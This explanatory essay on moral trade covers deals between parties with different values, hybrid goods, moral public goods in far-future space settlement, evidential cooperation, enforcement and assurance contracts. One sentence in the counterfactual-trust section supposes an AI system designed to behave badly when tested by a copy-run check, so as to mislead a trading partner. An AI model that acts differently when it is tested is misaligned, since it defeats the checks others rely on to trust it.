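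Sometimes each deal on its own would leave one party worse off, but combining deals would suit both. Ord imagines two people who plan to spend a Sunday afternoon on separate projects that reflect their different moral views. They would achieve a lot more as a team, but each thinks the other's project so much less valuable that joining it would be slightly worse than working alone.

Suppose two people, Mara and Leo, each get 10 units of value from working separately. Working together on Mara's project is worth 24 to her and 8 to Leo, and working together on Leo's is worth 8 to her and 24 to him, so neither would agree to join the other's project. If the same choice came up every week, they could take turns and average 16 each. If they have only one afternoon, they can toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, which also gives each of them 16 on average. Any chance between one in eight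 and seven in eight that Mara's project wins would leave them both better off on average than working alone, so they could adjust the odds if one of them had more bargaining power.

A side payment may let them do even better. Suppose $100 for Mara's favourite charity is worth 2 units to her, $100 for Leo's is worth 1 unit to him, and neither cares about the other's charity. They could both work on Leo's project, and in return he could redirect $500 from his charity to hers. Mara would then get 18 units and Leo 19, so both would do better than by tossing a coin.

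The payment works well because Mara gains two units for each one Leo loses. If he improved her odds in the lottery instead, he would lose one unit for each one she gained. If she had paid him, she would have lost two units for each one he gained, and the lottery would have been better. Ord observes that when cases like this allow side payments, some payment will beat any lottery unless the value of an extra dollar changes a lot as the payment grows.

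People won't always accept money in a trade. Tomasik notes that they seem to become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money for it, but more willing to give it up in return for another sacred value. Rivals over a holy site might therefore reject any sum of money but consider an exchange involving a second holy site.

### Making one thing that serves two values

Parties can also design a hybrid good, which is something new that scores highly on both their values. In Forethought's example, hedonists care only about bliss and another group cares mainly about wisdom. Each group might find a society built purely for the other's value almost worthless, but they might be able to create one whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Two values are resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully at once.

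Suppose two holders of linear values have equal resources, and each would otherwise build its own ideal, which is worth nothing to the other. Each then gets half of the value it could get from all the resources together. If they pool their resources and make a hybrid that gives each of them a share *h* of that maximum, their gain multiplier is

*h* ÷ ½ = 2*h*.

The hybrid is worth making only if *h* is more than one half, and since *h* can't exceed 1, neither party can more than double its value. A society 80 percent as good as possible by both standards would multiply each party's value by 1.6. Forethought notes that even a hybrid that reached 99.999 percent for both would only double it.

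The limit is lower if the parties already get something from each other's ideals. Suppose the hedonists and the lovers of wisdom each consider the other's ideal society a fifth as good as their own. Without a deal, each party gets 60 percent of its maximum, so a hybrid society has to deliver more than 60 percent to be worthwhile. Even a perfect hybrid would raise the value each party gets by only two thirds.

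The parties can also make smaller changes and keep their resources separate. In another Forethought example, two people each have a galaxy, and one cares about pleasure while the other cares about freedom. The first could give up a little pleasure to make her blissful society freer, and the second could give up a little freedom to make his free society more pleasant. If each change lowers the galaxy's value to its owner by 5 percent and gives the other person 40 percent of the value of an ideal galaxy, both end up with 1.35 times the value they had before.

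Changes like these are most useful when one side cares a lot about something the other can provide at little sacrifice. Tomasik imagines a future in which most groups run computer programs with parts that suffer. A few people, the reformers, want above all to prevent suffering, and they offer the others some of their stars and planets to switch to slightly less efficient programs that do not suffer. Suppose the reformers hold 5 percent of all resources, and the switch would make everyone else's resources 2 percent less productive. If the reformers hand over half of what they have, the others' holdings rise from 95 to 97.5 percent of the total. After the switch, those holdings are as productive as 95.55 percent was before. The others end up slightly better off, and the reformers have removed the suffering from nearly all the computing in the universe.

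A hybrid can benefit both parties even if it suits one much better than the other. Suppose that spending all their combined resources on a hybrid would give one of two equal parties 90 percent of its maximum and the other only 30 percent. The second party would refuse, since it could get 50 percent on its own. But they could spend 60 percent of the resources on the hybrid and let the second party use the other 40 percent as it liked. The first party would then get 54 percent of its maximum and the second 58 percent. For two equal parties with linear values, a hybrid can make both better off whenever the two percentages it would give them at full spending add up to more than 100.

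### Hybrids and bargaining leverage

A party that can make a hybrid can also get a larger share. Tomasik's paperclip maximiser has twice the power of his staple maximiser, so if they can only divide resources between pure paperclips and pure staples, the staple maximiser gets a third. Suppose someone finds a way to design staples with room for paperclips inside, but not the reverse. The staple maximiser has no reason of its own to add the paperclips, but it can offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources.

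Suppose the new staples contain 30 percent as many paperclips as the same matter would if made only into paperclips, and that adding them takes nothing away from the staples. If the staple maximiser gets 40 percent of the resources, the paperclip maximiser makes paperclips from the other 60 percent and gets the equivalent of another 12 percent inside the staples. It ends up with 72 percent of its maximum, compared with two thirds before. It would still gain if the staple maximiser got anything up to about 47 percent, and Nash's rule gives the staple maximiser a little over 40. The staple maximiser's share grows only because it has something useful to offer, since it is no more likely to win a fight than before.

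### Why linear values may have few good hybrids

Moorhouse and MacAskill, who also wrote Forethought's 2025 essay, doubt that linear values will often be resource-compatible. In *No Easy Eutopia* they argue that, by most moral standards, a few uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. Under a linear value, the total is the sum of the value in each place, so there is some best arrangement of matter to repeat as often as possible. It might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. A joint project that changed that arrangement to suit another party would probably lose most of its value.

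An inefficient hybrid is easier to accept for a party with satiable values. If the hybrid delivers only a tenth as much value per star as the party's ideal, the party may be able to make up the difference by using ten times as many stars. A party with linear values can't do this, because it already wants every star it can get.

Moorhouse and MacAskill cite several kinds of evidence that value is so uneven. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all include a few very large figures and many small ones. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the value of different uses of a galaxy. The argument also has a gap. It shows that most uses of resources would be poor by any one standard, but not that the best uses by two different standards are far apart. If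 the happiest possible minds were also among the wisest, the same minds could satisfy both hedonists and lovers of wisdom.

Their 2025 essay gives a better reason to think the best uses are very different. Today, people who think wellbeing is pleasure and people who think it is getting what you want agree on most practical matters, because good health helps with both. With more advanced technology, each group could pursue its own idea of wellbeing much further. A life designed only for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy. The two ideals would then have much less in common than they seem to now.

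Even people with the same moral theory could disagree about how to use a galaxy. Two classical utilitarians would both want as much happiness as possible, but they could disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, or what sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. Each might then regard the other's galaxies as mostly wasted.

People with similar values can therefore be worse trading partners than people with different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. They agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so no hybrid would satisfy them both. Either of them might do better trading with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. She might not mind, for instance, if people worshipped in a forest, as long as they left the trees alone.

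Superintelligent negotiators could search for hybrids far more thoroughly than people can, and Forethought expects there to be enormous numbers of these negotiators, with plenty of time to look. They would probably find any hybrid that existed, but their ability to search doesn't make it more likely that one exists.

### More than two parties

With more parties, a good hybrid would bring larger gains. If *n* parties with linear values and equal resources each build their own ideal, and none values what the others build, each gets 1/*n* of its maximum. A hybrid that gives each party a fraction *h* of its maximum is worth making if *h* is more than 1/*n*, and each party then gets *nh* times what it would get by building separately.

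| Equal holders | Share of maximum without trade | Multiplier if a hybrid gives everyone half | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 (no gain) | 2 |
| 10 | 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 100 |

The difficulty is that a single design has to satisfy everyone. Suppose there are a million ways to use a galaxy, and each party has a thousand that would give it at least half of its maximum. If the parties' tastes are unrelated, we should expect about one of the million to suit any given pair. Three parties need only a third of their maximum each, but even if that raised the number of designs good enough for each party to 2,000, the expected number that suited all three would be 0.008. Ten parties need only a tenth each, and if 100,000 designs gave each of them that much, the expected number that suited all ten would be 0.0001.

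Real tastes are related, and people who share a history and a biology may find more common ground than this. Parties can also form smaller groups. If 100 parties split into pairs and each pair had an excellent hybrid, everyone could nearly double their value. Larger gains would require hybrids that work for larger groups, and a hundredfold gain would require one that is nearly ideal for all 100 value systems. Forethought doubts that any hybrid would be, and sees more promise in goods that all the parties already value a little.

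## When do many parties gain by paying for something they all value?

Many parties may not need to design a hybrid, because they may already want the same thing to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Such a thing is a moral public good. Examples include relieving poverty in distant countries and ending factory farming. Everyone who wants a moral public good benefits once it exists, even if they paid nothing, so each would like the others to pay.

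Milton Friedman described this problem in private charity in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, so he benefited from its relief, but he benefited equally whoever paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to help the poor "provided everyone else did", and give less without that assurance. Friedman thought public pressure could provide the assurance in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one. Though he was a leading advocate of small government, he accepted this as a justification for using taxes to relieve poverty. He saw no way to decide how much to spend except by how much tax most people were willing to impose on themselves.

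Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, built a formal theory on the same idea. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000 a year and Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. Moving some of Mutt's money to Jeff can then be a Pareto improvement. If they were the only two people, Mutt would probably give Jeff the money himself. When many people are in Mutt's position, each can leave the giving to the others, so a tax may get them all something they want but would not pay for separately.

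Other economists had doubts. Kuehn (2022), in *The Hardest of All the Problems*, recounts how James Buchanan, a colleague of Hochman and Rodgers, first made an even broader case for redistribution and then largely rejected it by the mid-1970s. *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (Warr, 1982) presents a model in which people who still give privately respond to a small tax-funded transfer by cutting their own gifts by exactly the same amount. Such transfers therefore do nothing for the poor until they have driven private giving to zero.

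The term "moral public good" comes from *Moral public goods* (2020), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He was replying to Friedman's son David, who had argued that donations could help the poor as well as taxes could. Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble has 10,000 times a peasant's income and cares as much about herself as about all the peasants put together. Welfare grows with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares only a millionth as much about any one peasant as about herself, so giving away a dollar is worth only a hundredth as much to her as keeping it. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, however, the peasants get $1,000, which is worth ten times as much to each noble as keeping her dollar.

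Christiano writes that the nobles would prefer a 90 percent income tax, with the proceeds shared equally, to no tax. On his assumptions, they would barely prefer it. They would most prefer a rate of about 45 percent, which would leave the two classes with equal total incomes. Each noble would then have 55 percent of her old income, and each peasant would have five and a half times as much as before.

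The example holds for a wide range of numbers. The nobles would still vote for some tax if they cared only a fifth as much about the peasants, but they would have to care more than a hundred times as much before they gave anything on their own. The minimum concern that makes a private gift worthwhile is 1,000 times the minimum that makes a tax worthwhile, a factor equal to the number of nobles. In a country with a hundred million taxpayers, the factor would be a hundred million.

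### A million galaxies

In its 2026 essay, Forethought applies this reasoning to space. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill hers with simulations of herself or with "consensium", Forethought's term for something that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Each owner has linear values, cares a thousand times as much about simulations of herself as about the same amount of consensium, and puts almost no value on simulations of anyone else.

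Suppose a galaxy of consensium is worth 1 unit to every owner, and a galaxy of an owner's own simulations is worth 1,000 units to her. Without a deal, each owner builds simulations and gets 1,000 units. If they all agree to build consensium instead, there are a million galaxies of it, which are worth 1,000,000 units to each owner. The gain multiplier is 1,000, even though everyone has given up the simulations they wanted most.

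If *N* equal owners each value the shared good at a fraction *m* of their private good, the multiplier is *Nm*. The same formula applies to a hybrid, and consensium would be a very poor hybrid because it gives each party only a thousandth of its maximum. Two owners would lose by building it, since their multiplier would be 0.002, but a million owners would have a multiplier of 1,000, because each additional owner contributes another galaxy and needs only a weak preference for consensium.

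The deal can work without all of the owners. In a group of 10,000, each owner would get ten times as much as she would separately, and any group larger than 1,000 would gain. But an owner does best if the others build consensium and she does not. If she alone kept her galaxy for simulations, she would get 1,000,999 units instead of 1,000,000. Every owner has the same reason to refuse, and if they all refused, each would get only 1,000 units.

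The example also assumes equal ownership. Suppose one person owns 500,000 of the galaxies. Filling them with simulations of herself is worth 500 million units to her, while a million galaxies of consensium are worth one million, so she would refuse to join the agreement. In general, an owner gains from an agreement to put everything into the shared good only if she holds less than the fraction *m* of the combined resources, which here means fewer than 1,000 galaxies. The others could still make the agreement without her. If they had about half a galaxy each, they would still multiply their value by about a thousand, but they would produce only half as much consensium.

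Forethought counts such deals as moral trade. By Ord's definition, this is right if the owners' private goods reflect different moral views, as when one owner wants her culture to flourish and another wants a society run by his religion. If the owners only want to please themselves, the deal would work just as well among people with identical moral views. It is then better described as an agreement to pay for a public good, although the arithmetic doesn't change.

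### One ruler, a crowd, and a crowd that coordinates

Forethought also has a more detailed model, in which people need ordinary goods as well. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here x is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is the total everyone spends on consensium. There are 10 billion people, and the world's wealth is $100 trillion.

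The results depend on what one more dollar adds in each use. A dollar on basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls as the person buys more. A dollar on simulations always adds 0.025, and a dollar on consensium always adds 5 × 10⁻¹², which is five billion times less.

Suppose first that a single ruler controls everything. She buys basics until another dollar on them adds no more than a dollar on simulations would:

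1/(2√x) = 0.025, so √x = 20 and x = 400.

She spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations of herself. She buys no consensium because a dollar would do five billion times as much for her elsewhere.

Suppose the wealth is instead divided equally, so that each of the 10 billion people has $10,000. If they do not coordinate, each faces the ruler's choice on a smaller budget and spends $400 on basics, $9,600 on simulations and, like the ruler, nothing on consensium.

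Finally, suppose they agree that everyone will contribute the same amount to consensium. Each dollar a person gives now comes with a dollar from everybody else, so it buys $10 billion of consensium. This is worth

10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05,

or twice as much as a dollar of simulations. Nobody buys simulations any more. They buy basics only until 1/(2√x) = 0.05, which gives x = 100, and put their other $9,900 into consensium.

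| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Consensium | Utility of each decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Coordination redirects nearly all of the world's wealth from simulations to consensium, but it does not quite double the value each person gets, because consensium is worth only twice as much per dollar as simulations even when everyone contributes. The amount people spend on a shared good is therefore a poor guide to how much they have gained from trade.

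The same calculation shows how many contributors the deal needs. If *N* people contribute equally, a dollar from each is worth *N* × 5 × 10⁻¹² to every one of them. This is more than the 0.025 they would get from simulations only if

*N* > 0.025 / (5 × 10⁻¹²) = 5 billion.

Because people value both goods linearly, they switch abruptly at this point. If 4.9 billion people shared the $100 trillion, they would spend nothing on consensium however well they coordinated, whereas 5.1 billion people would spend about $98 trillion on it. But the larger group's utility would rise by only about 2 percent, because they would be so close to the point of indifference. Larger gains need a population well above the threshold. With 100 billion people who each had $10,000, coordination would multiply everyone's utility by about 19.

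Forethought chose these numbers for illustration. It thinks people could quite plausibly value their private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, but finds a ratio of a few billion only somewhat plausible. At a ratio of a few thousand, several thousand equal power holders would be enough. These ratios are guesses, because nobody has measured how strongly people would feel about goods in galaxies they will never visit.

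A ruler who has no interest in a shared good may still pay for it to stay in power. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue this in *Liberalism Forever* using selectorate theory, which explains what leaders spend money on by how many supporters they need. Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion either on cash for her supporters or on a public good worth $1,000 to each of them. If she needs only 1,000 supporters, she can give each $1 million, so cash is the better way to keep them loyal. If she needs five million, she can give each only $200, so the public good is better. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this to change in the far future. But a ruler would have this reason to fund a moral public good only if her supporters cared enough about it to prefer it to cash.

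### Other kinds of preferences

These results depend on people having linear values. For several other kinds of preferences, Forethought finds that coordination never reduces spending on the shared good, but spreading power more widely sometimes reduces it. The table below covers four cases, each comparing 100 people with equal resources to a single ruler who has the same preferences and controls everything.

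| Preferences | One ruler | 100 people, uncoordinated | 100 people, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with the shared good worth 2% as much as the private one | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Diminishing returns: √x + 0.1√g | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| A fixed tenth of each budget for shared goods | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Private wants satisfied by 1 unit each, out of 1,000 in all; shared good worth 0.1% as much | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |

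*Share of all resources spent on the shared good.*

In the second row, each extra unit of either good adds less utility than the one before. If utility is √x + *k*√g, we can find how spending is divided by setting the value of the last unit equal in both uses. For every unit of private spending, a ruler spends *k*² on the shared good, *N* uncoordinated people spend *k*²/*N*, and *N* coordinated people spend *k*²*N*. With *k* = 0.1 and *N* = 100, these amounts are 0.01, 0.0001 and 1.

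The ruler spends about a hundred times as much on the shared good as the uncoordinated crowd because she soon runs out of private uses that bring her much. Each of the 100 people in the crowd has a small budget and many private wants still to meet. When they coordinate, they spend more on the shared good than she does. If each has 100 units, coordination also raises each person's utility from about 10.1 to about 14.1.

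Economists who study voluntary gifts to public goods have found similar effects. *Should Income Inequality be Praised?*, a working paper, starts from an earlier finding that equal incomes cannot give the greatest total welfare when there is a single public good. It shows that this may not hold with several public goods, where making incomes more equal can also raise welfare. Even perfect coordination does not usually make the distribution of wealth irrelevant. In *Independence of Allocative Efficiency from Distribution in the Theory of Public Goods*, Cornes and Bergstrom (1983) asked when the efficient amount of a public good does not depend on who holds the income. Under some regularity conditions, this requires each person's utility to have the form A(Y)X + B(Y), where X is private spending, Y is the public good, and A is the same function for everyone, so that an extra dollar of private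 spending is worth the same to rich and poor.

The third row describes people who set aside a fixed share of their budget for shared goods, so they spend the same amount even when coordination makes those goods cheaper. Forethought thinks this matches how people behave today, since donors rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that charities are more effective than they thought. But few donors have ever faced an offer in which everyone else would match their gift, so their current behavior is limited evidence of how they would respond to one.

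Treating this case as a public good is also a problem because, as Forethought notes, a person who behaves this way gets utility from what she herself gives, whereas a person who wants a public good cares about the total. Suppose instead that utility is 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln g, where x is what a person spends on herself and g is everyone's combined spending on the shared good. A ruler and a coordinated crowd would each spend 10 percent on the shared good, but 100 uncoordinated people would spend only about 0.1 percent. Coordination therefore matters unless people care about doing their part and not about the result.

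In the last row, private wants can be fully satisfied. A ruler spends 1 unit on herself and the other 999 on the shared good. A crowd of 100 first spends 1 unit on each person, which leaves 900 for the shared good. Coordination does not raise that amount, because a unit of private spending is worth 1 to each person, while a unit from everyone for the shared good is worth only 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 to each person. If people valued the shared good more than a hundredth as much as their private wants, the coordinated crowd would put all 1,000 units into it, more than the ruler's 999.

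The ruler's advantage in this case comes entirely from leaving 99 other people with nothing, and it is small when resources are plentiful. With a billion units to spend, the ruler would put 999,999,999 into the shared good and the crowd would put in 999,999,900. The advantage matters more when resources are scarce. With only 50 units, the ruler would spend 49 on the shared good and the crowd would spend nothing.

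It is hard to say which of these cases would best describe future power holders. Forethought favours linear values partly because any one party controls so little of the universe. Even if extra happiness matters less when there is already a lot, each party can change the total only slightly, so each unit it adds will be worth about as much as the last. This is a reason to expect linear values for shared goods, but not for private ones. If only private wants have diminishing returns of the kind in the second row, the ranking is nearly the same as before. A coordinated crowd spends at least as much on the shared good as a ruler, and a ruler spends at least as much as an uncoordinated crowd.

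### Which shared goods would win

With linear values and enough coordination, it hardly matters how altruistic people are. In the galaxy example, an owner would gain by putting her whole galaxy into consensium whether she valued it half as much as her simulations or only a ten-thousandth as much. It matters far more which goods people agree to fund.

People also have to choose whom to coordinate with, and the good with the widest appeal may not be the best choice. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to simulations of himself, 0.01 if it benefits his nation, and 0.0001 if it goes to consensium. There are 10 billion people, of whom a billion are nationalists of the same nation. If he coordinates with everyone on consensium, his multiplier is 10 billion × 0.0001, or a million. He does better by coordinating with his fellow nationalists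 on their national good, which gives him a multiplier of a billion × 0.01, or ten million.

A person prefers a group of size *S* funding a good worth *v* to a group of size *L* funding a good worth *w* if *Sv* > *Lw*. A universal good therefore wins only if the group grows by a larger factor than the good's value to each person shrinks. If the world consisted of ten nations like this one, each would fund its own national good and consensium would get nothing. Their citizens would still do far better by their own values than with no deal, but someone who cared only about consensium would gain nothing.

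Some shared goals would be worthless or harmful by other people's standards. Forethought imagines people who agree to leave large parts of space as nature reserves, which it considers worthless, or to punish wrongdoers excessively, which it considers bad. Without an agreement, these people would have spent the resources on themselves, which would have had some value. Forethought does not expect such cases to outweigh the good ones, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. This suggests that harmful agreements will be less common than harmless ones, but it does not show how much harm they could do.

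If there is an objectively best use of resources, many people might care about it at least a little, which would make it a strong candidate for funding. But people might agree on something close to it and still miss most of the value. For instance, they may care especially about minds like their own and fill the galaxies with happy human societies, even if other kinds of minds could flourish more with the same resources.

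Coordination also requires people to share some goals but not all of them. People with no common goals would have no shared good to fund, while those who wanted exactly the same things would fund them without a deal. Any group that shares a goal can make its own deal, so not everyone has to agree.

### Cooperating with agents too far away to meet

The universe may contain a vast number of civilisations too far apart ever to affect one another. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposed that they could cooperate anyway, an idea now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. If a player faces an exact copy of herself, the copy will choose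 as she does, so by cooperating she learns that the copy is cooperating too. Similarly, someone who spends a dollar on consensium gets evidence that distant agents who reason as she does are also spending on it. She values their consensium, but would not have valued their simulations of themselves. She also has no reason to free-ride, because if she spends the dollar on herself, she should expect them to do the same. Even a sole ruler could gain this way. In the model above, the ruler would fund consensium if more than five billion correlated agents shared her taste for it for every one that shared her private values. Forethought thinks the ratio could be far higher, though the essay's authors disagree about how high.

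This requires a contested view of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, as usually understood, an agent should consider only what its choice will cause, and a choice on Earth causes nothing in a civilisation beyond reach. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice is evidence for. Even if evidential decision theory is right, the agent's choice may be evidence mainly about agents that share its values. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction co-written by Chi Nguyen, gives a model with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share a given agent's values. Each can take $1 for its own values or divide $3 equally among everyone's. The agent's choice raises the chance that each agent with its values will choose the same way by 0.2 percentage points, and the chance that each of the others will by 0.1 points. Taking the dollar then brings its values about $21, and sharing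 brings them about $30. If the chance for each of the others rose by only 0.05 points, sharing would bring about $15, and the agent should take the dollar. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents may well be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, at least among humans and early AI systems. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, adds that the agents would also have to settle on the same compromise without communicating, and that some of them might do better by making a narrower compromise among themselves.

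## What enforcement does moral trade need?

All the deals described so far depend on someone keeping a promise, except evidential cooperation, if it works. Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other party will do what it promised. Counterfactual trust is confidence that it would not have done the same thing without the deal. Victoria needs to trust both that Paul has given up meat and that he did it because of her donations.

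A customer buying apples from a greengrocer needs little trust. She can see the apples, she pays as she takes them, and she can be fairly sure that the grocer would not have given them away. A moral trade is more often a promise to act in a certain way for years, out of the other party's sight. But some trades need trust only briefly. Two people who each vote for the other's policy, for example, only need to trust each other until both have voted.

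### Checking and penalties

Friends may simply trust each other. Strangers can check periodically, for instance by asking for donation receipts at the end of the tax year, and end the deal if the other side has broken it. This turns a single prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one. Suppose each party gets 2 units a year when both keep the deal and 1 when neither does. A party that cheats while the other is honest gets 3 that year, and then the deal ends. Cheating therefore gains 1 unit now and loses 1 in every later year that the deal would have lasted. If the deal always has a chance δ of lasting another year, the expected loss is δ/(1 − δ), so a party does better by staying honest when δ is more than one half.

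That calculation assumes that the honest party finds out. Anomaly (2017) argues in *Trust, Trade, and Moral Progress* that cheats rarely prosper where people deal with one another repeatedly and news about cheats spreads easily. Moral trades are still rare and mostly private, so little news about cheats spreads.

Escrow can make up for infrequent checks. Each party deposits money with a third party and loses the deposit if it is caught breaking the deal. If cheating is worth *c* to Paul, and Victoria has a chance *q* of catching him, a deposit of *D* deters him when *qD* > *c*. If eating meat in secret is worth $300 a year to him and she would catch him 5 percent of the time, he has to deposit more than $6,000. Ord compares this to contract law, where a court makes it expensive for an actor to back out of a film but does not force the actor to make it.

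Deposits work less well for wealth that does not exist yet. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that nobody can put a future galaxy in escrow, and that common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that nobody has made yet. If governments auction galaxies, the parties can stake the money they would have bid. But if every citizen gets an equal share instead, today's money may be such a tiny fraction of what people will own that depositing it won't deter anyone from breaking the agreement.

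The enforcement a deal needs also depends on the parties' ethics. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, a person should break her side of a deal if nobody could punish her and her reputation would not suffer. Someone who thinks breaking promises is always wrong is a safer partner. People who want to maximize total wellbeing are usually consequentialists, so some of the linear parties with the most to gain from large trades would be among the hardest to trust without enforcement.

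### What would have happened anyway

Suppose Victoria values Paul's vegetarianism at 100 units and her donations cost her 40. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he would have given up meat anyway, the deal is worth 0.7 × 100 − 40 = 30 units to her. She should refuse if she thinks that chance is above 60 percent.

Contract law can't help her, because a court can only penalise what it can establish. It can examine receipts, but it can't establish what Paul would have done without the deal, and Paul may not know himself. A long series of dealings makes factual trust easier but makes this problem worse, because it is harder to guess what someone would otherwise be doing in ten years. Ord thinks the problem is smallest when the deal lasts no more than a year or so and each party can rely on the other's honest opinion of what they would otherwise have done.

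A successful market might make things worse. If many people were buying promises of vegetarianism, *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) suggests, some people might eat meat only so that they could sell a promise to stop. (The same incentive drives extortion, which a later section covers.)

Power holders would face this problem too. A party that had always meant to build a society both blissful and wise could pretend to care only about bliss and ask for something in return for adding wisdom. Some claims about what a party would do without a trade are easier to believe. If an owner plainly prefers simulations of herself to everything else, nobody will suspect that she already planned to use her galaxy for the common good. A party that had handed its decisions to an AI system could also let others run a copy to see what it would do if they offered nothing, but a party that expected this test could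 design the system to behave badly in it.

### Assurance contracts

Deals among many people add the problem of free-riding. One remedy is an assurance contract, which works like this:

1. An organiser names a shared good, a contribution of, say, $1, and the number of signatures needed.
2. Everyone decides whether to sign without knowing what the others will do.
3. If enough people sign, all the signers pay and the money goes to the shared good. Otherwise nobody pays.

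The organiser could make the contract take effect only if everyone signs. Nobody could then free-ride, because the contract would fail if anyone stayed out. But it would also fail if one person stayed out by mistake, or if the organiser had misjudged what one person wanted. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 99.9 percent chance of signing, the contract would succeed only 37 percent of the time. With 10,000 such people, it would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts.

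Suppose instead that 90 percent is enough. A few refusals no longer matter, so each person can hope that the others will pay without her. Forethought models this choice. As in the galaxy example, *N* people each value the shared good at a fraction *m* of their private good. The contract needs a fraction *q* of them to sign. If it succeeds, a non-signer gets *mqN* and a signer gets *mqN* − 1. A person's signature changes the result only if exactly *qN* − 1 others sign. When everyone signs with the same probability and nobody can do better by changing her mind,

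Pr(exactly *qN* − 1 others sign) × (*mqN* − 1) = Pr(at least *qN* others sign) × 1.

The left side is what she expects to gain by changing the outcome, and the right side is what she expects to lose by paying for something she would have got anyway.

With 1,000 people, *m* at 1 percent and a threshold of 90 percent, success would give each signer $9 of value for her dollar. Yet each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. Larger groups need a higher return on each dollar, because one signature is less likely to be decisive. The equation implies that for an even chance of success, each dollar has to bring a signer about $13 of value in a group of 1,000, $380 in a group of a million and $3,800 in a group of 100 million.

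Forethought finds that a group of 100 million would succeed 99 percent of the time if *m* were 0.1 percent, but almost never if *m* were 0.001 percent, even though each dollar would still bring $900 of value. (The essay gives the chance in the second case as 0.001 percent, but solving its equation gives about 0.1 percent.) For a given *m*, larger groups do better, because the actual return grows in proportion to the group's size while the required return grows only with its square root. The million galaxy owners, for whom *m* is also 0.1 percent, would have about an 80 percent chance of success.

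The model leaves out some better outcomes. If exactly 900 of the 1,000 people sign and everyone knows who they are, each signer knows that the contract will fail without her, so none wants to withdraw. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that when a public good is all-or-nothing, voluntary participation can be stable and efficient in this way. But everyone would rather be one of the 100 who don't pay. An organiser could pick the 900 by lot, but all of them would then have to sign, so a single mistake could again make the contract fail.

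Other designs don't remove the difficulty. A dominant assurance contract pays signers a little if too few people sign. This rewards signing when the contract fails, but people free-ride because they hope it will succeed. Quadratic funding draws in donors by matching their gifts, but somebody has to supply the matching money.

### How general is the problem?

In *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods*, Saijo and Yamato (2009) prove that free-riding defeats a much wider class of schemes. In their model, people first choose whether to join a scheme for funding a shared good, and those who join then follow its rules. Anyone who stays out keeps her money and still enjoys whatever the members pay for.

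In one example, two people have 10 and 20 units of wealth, and the scheme charges each according to how much she values the good. If both join, the first person keeps 5 units and the scheme produces 11 units of the good. If she stays out, she keeps all 10 and the other still pays for 6. She ranks outcomes by multiplying what she keeps by the amount of the good, so joining scores 55 and staying out scores 60. The second person would also rather stay out if the first joins.

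Saijo and Yamato show that no scheme for funding a public good can meet a few mild conditions and always make everyone want to join. One condition, for groups of three or more, is that a newcomer does not increase the total that existing members pay. If a scheme charges people according to how much they value the good, the cases where everyone would join become rarer as the group grows, and eventually disappear.

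The theorem rules out only guaranteed full participation, so a smaller group might still fund a great deal. It also assumes that people know one another's wealth and preferences and that anyone can produce the good. It would not apply to an organiser who alone could produce the good and could refuse to do so unless everybody joined. This doesn't help with consensium, because an organiser with the power to stop people from building it in their own galaxies would not need a voluntary scheme. Real people may also cooperate more than the theory predicts. Saijo and Yamato mention experiments in which cooperation emerged through spite. As Forethought notes, the proof covers only some kinds of one-shot scheme, so a scheme with several rounds, in which people could see who had paid before, might do better.

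Forethought raises a problem for people who can edit their own values. Suppose that an organiser can read everyone's preferences and will offer each person a deal only if she would accept it. Someone who expects this could make herself stop caring about the shared good. The organiser would leave her out and the others would fund the good, so she would get what she originally valued without contributing. But everyone else who cares about the good has the same incentive, and if they all altered themselves, nobody would fund it.

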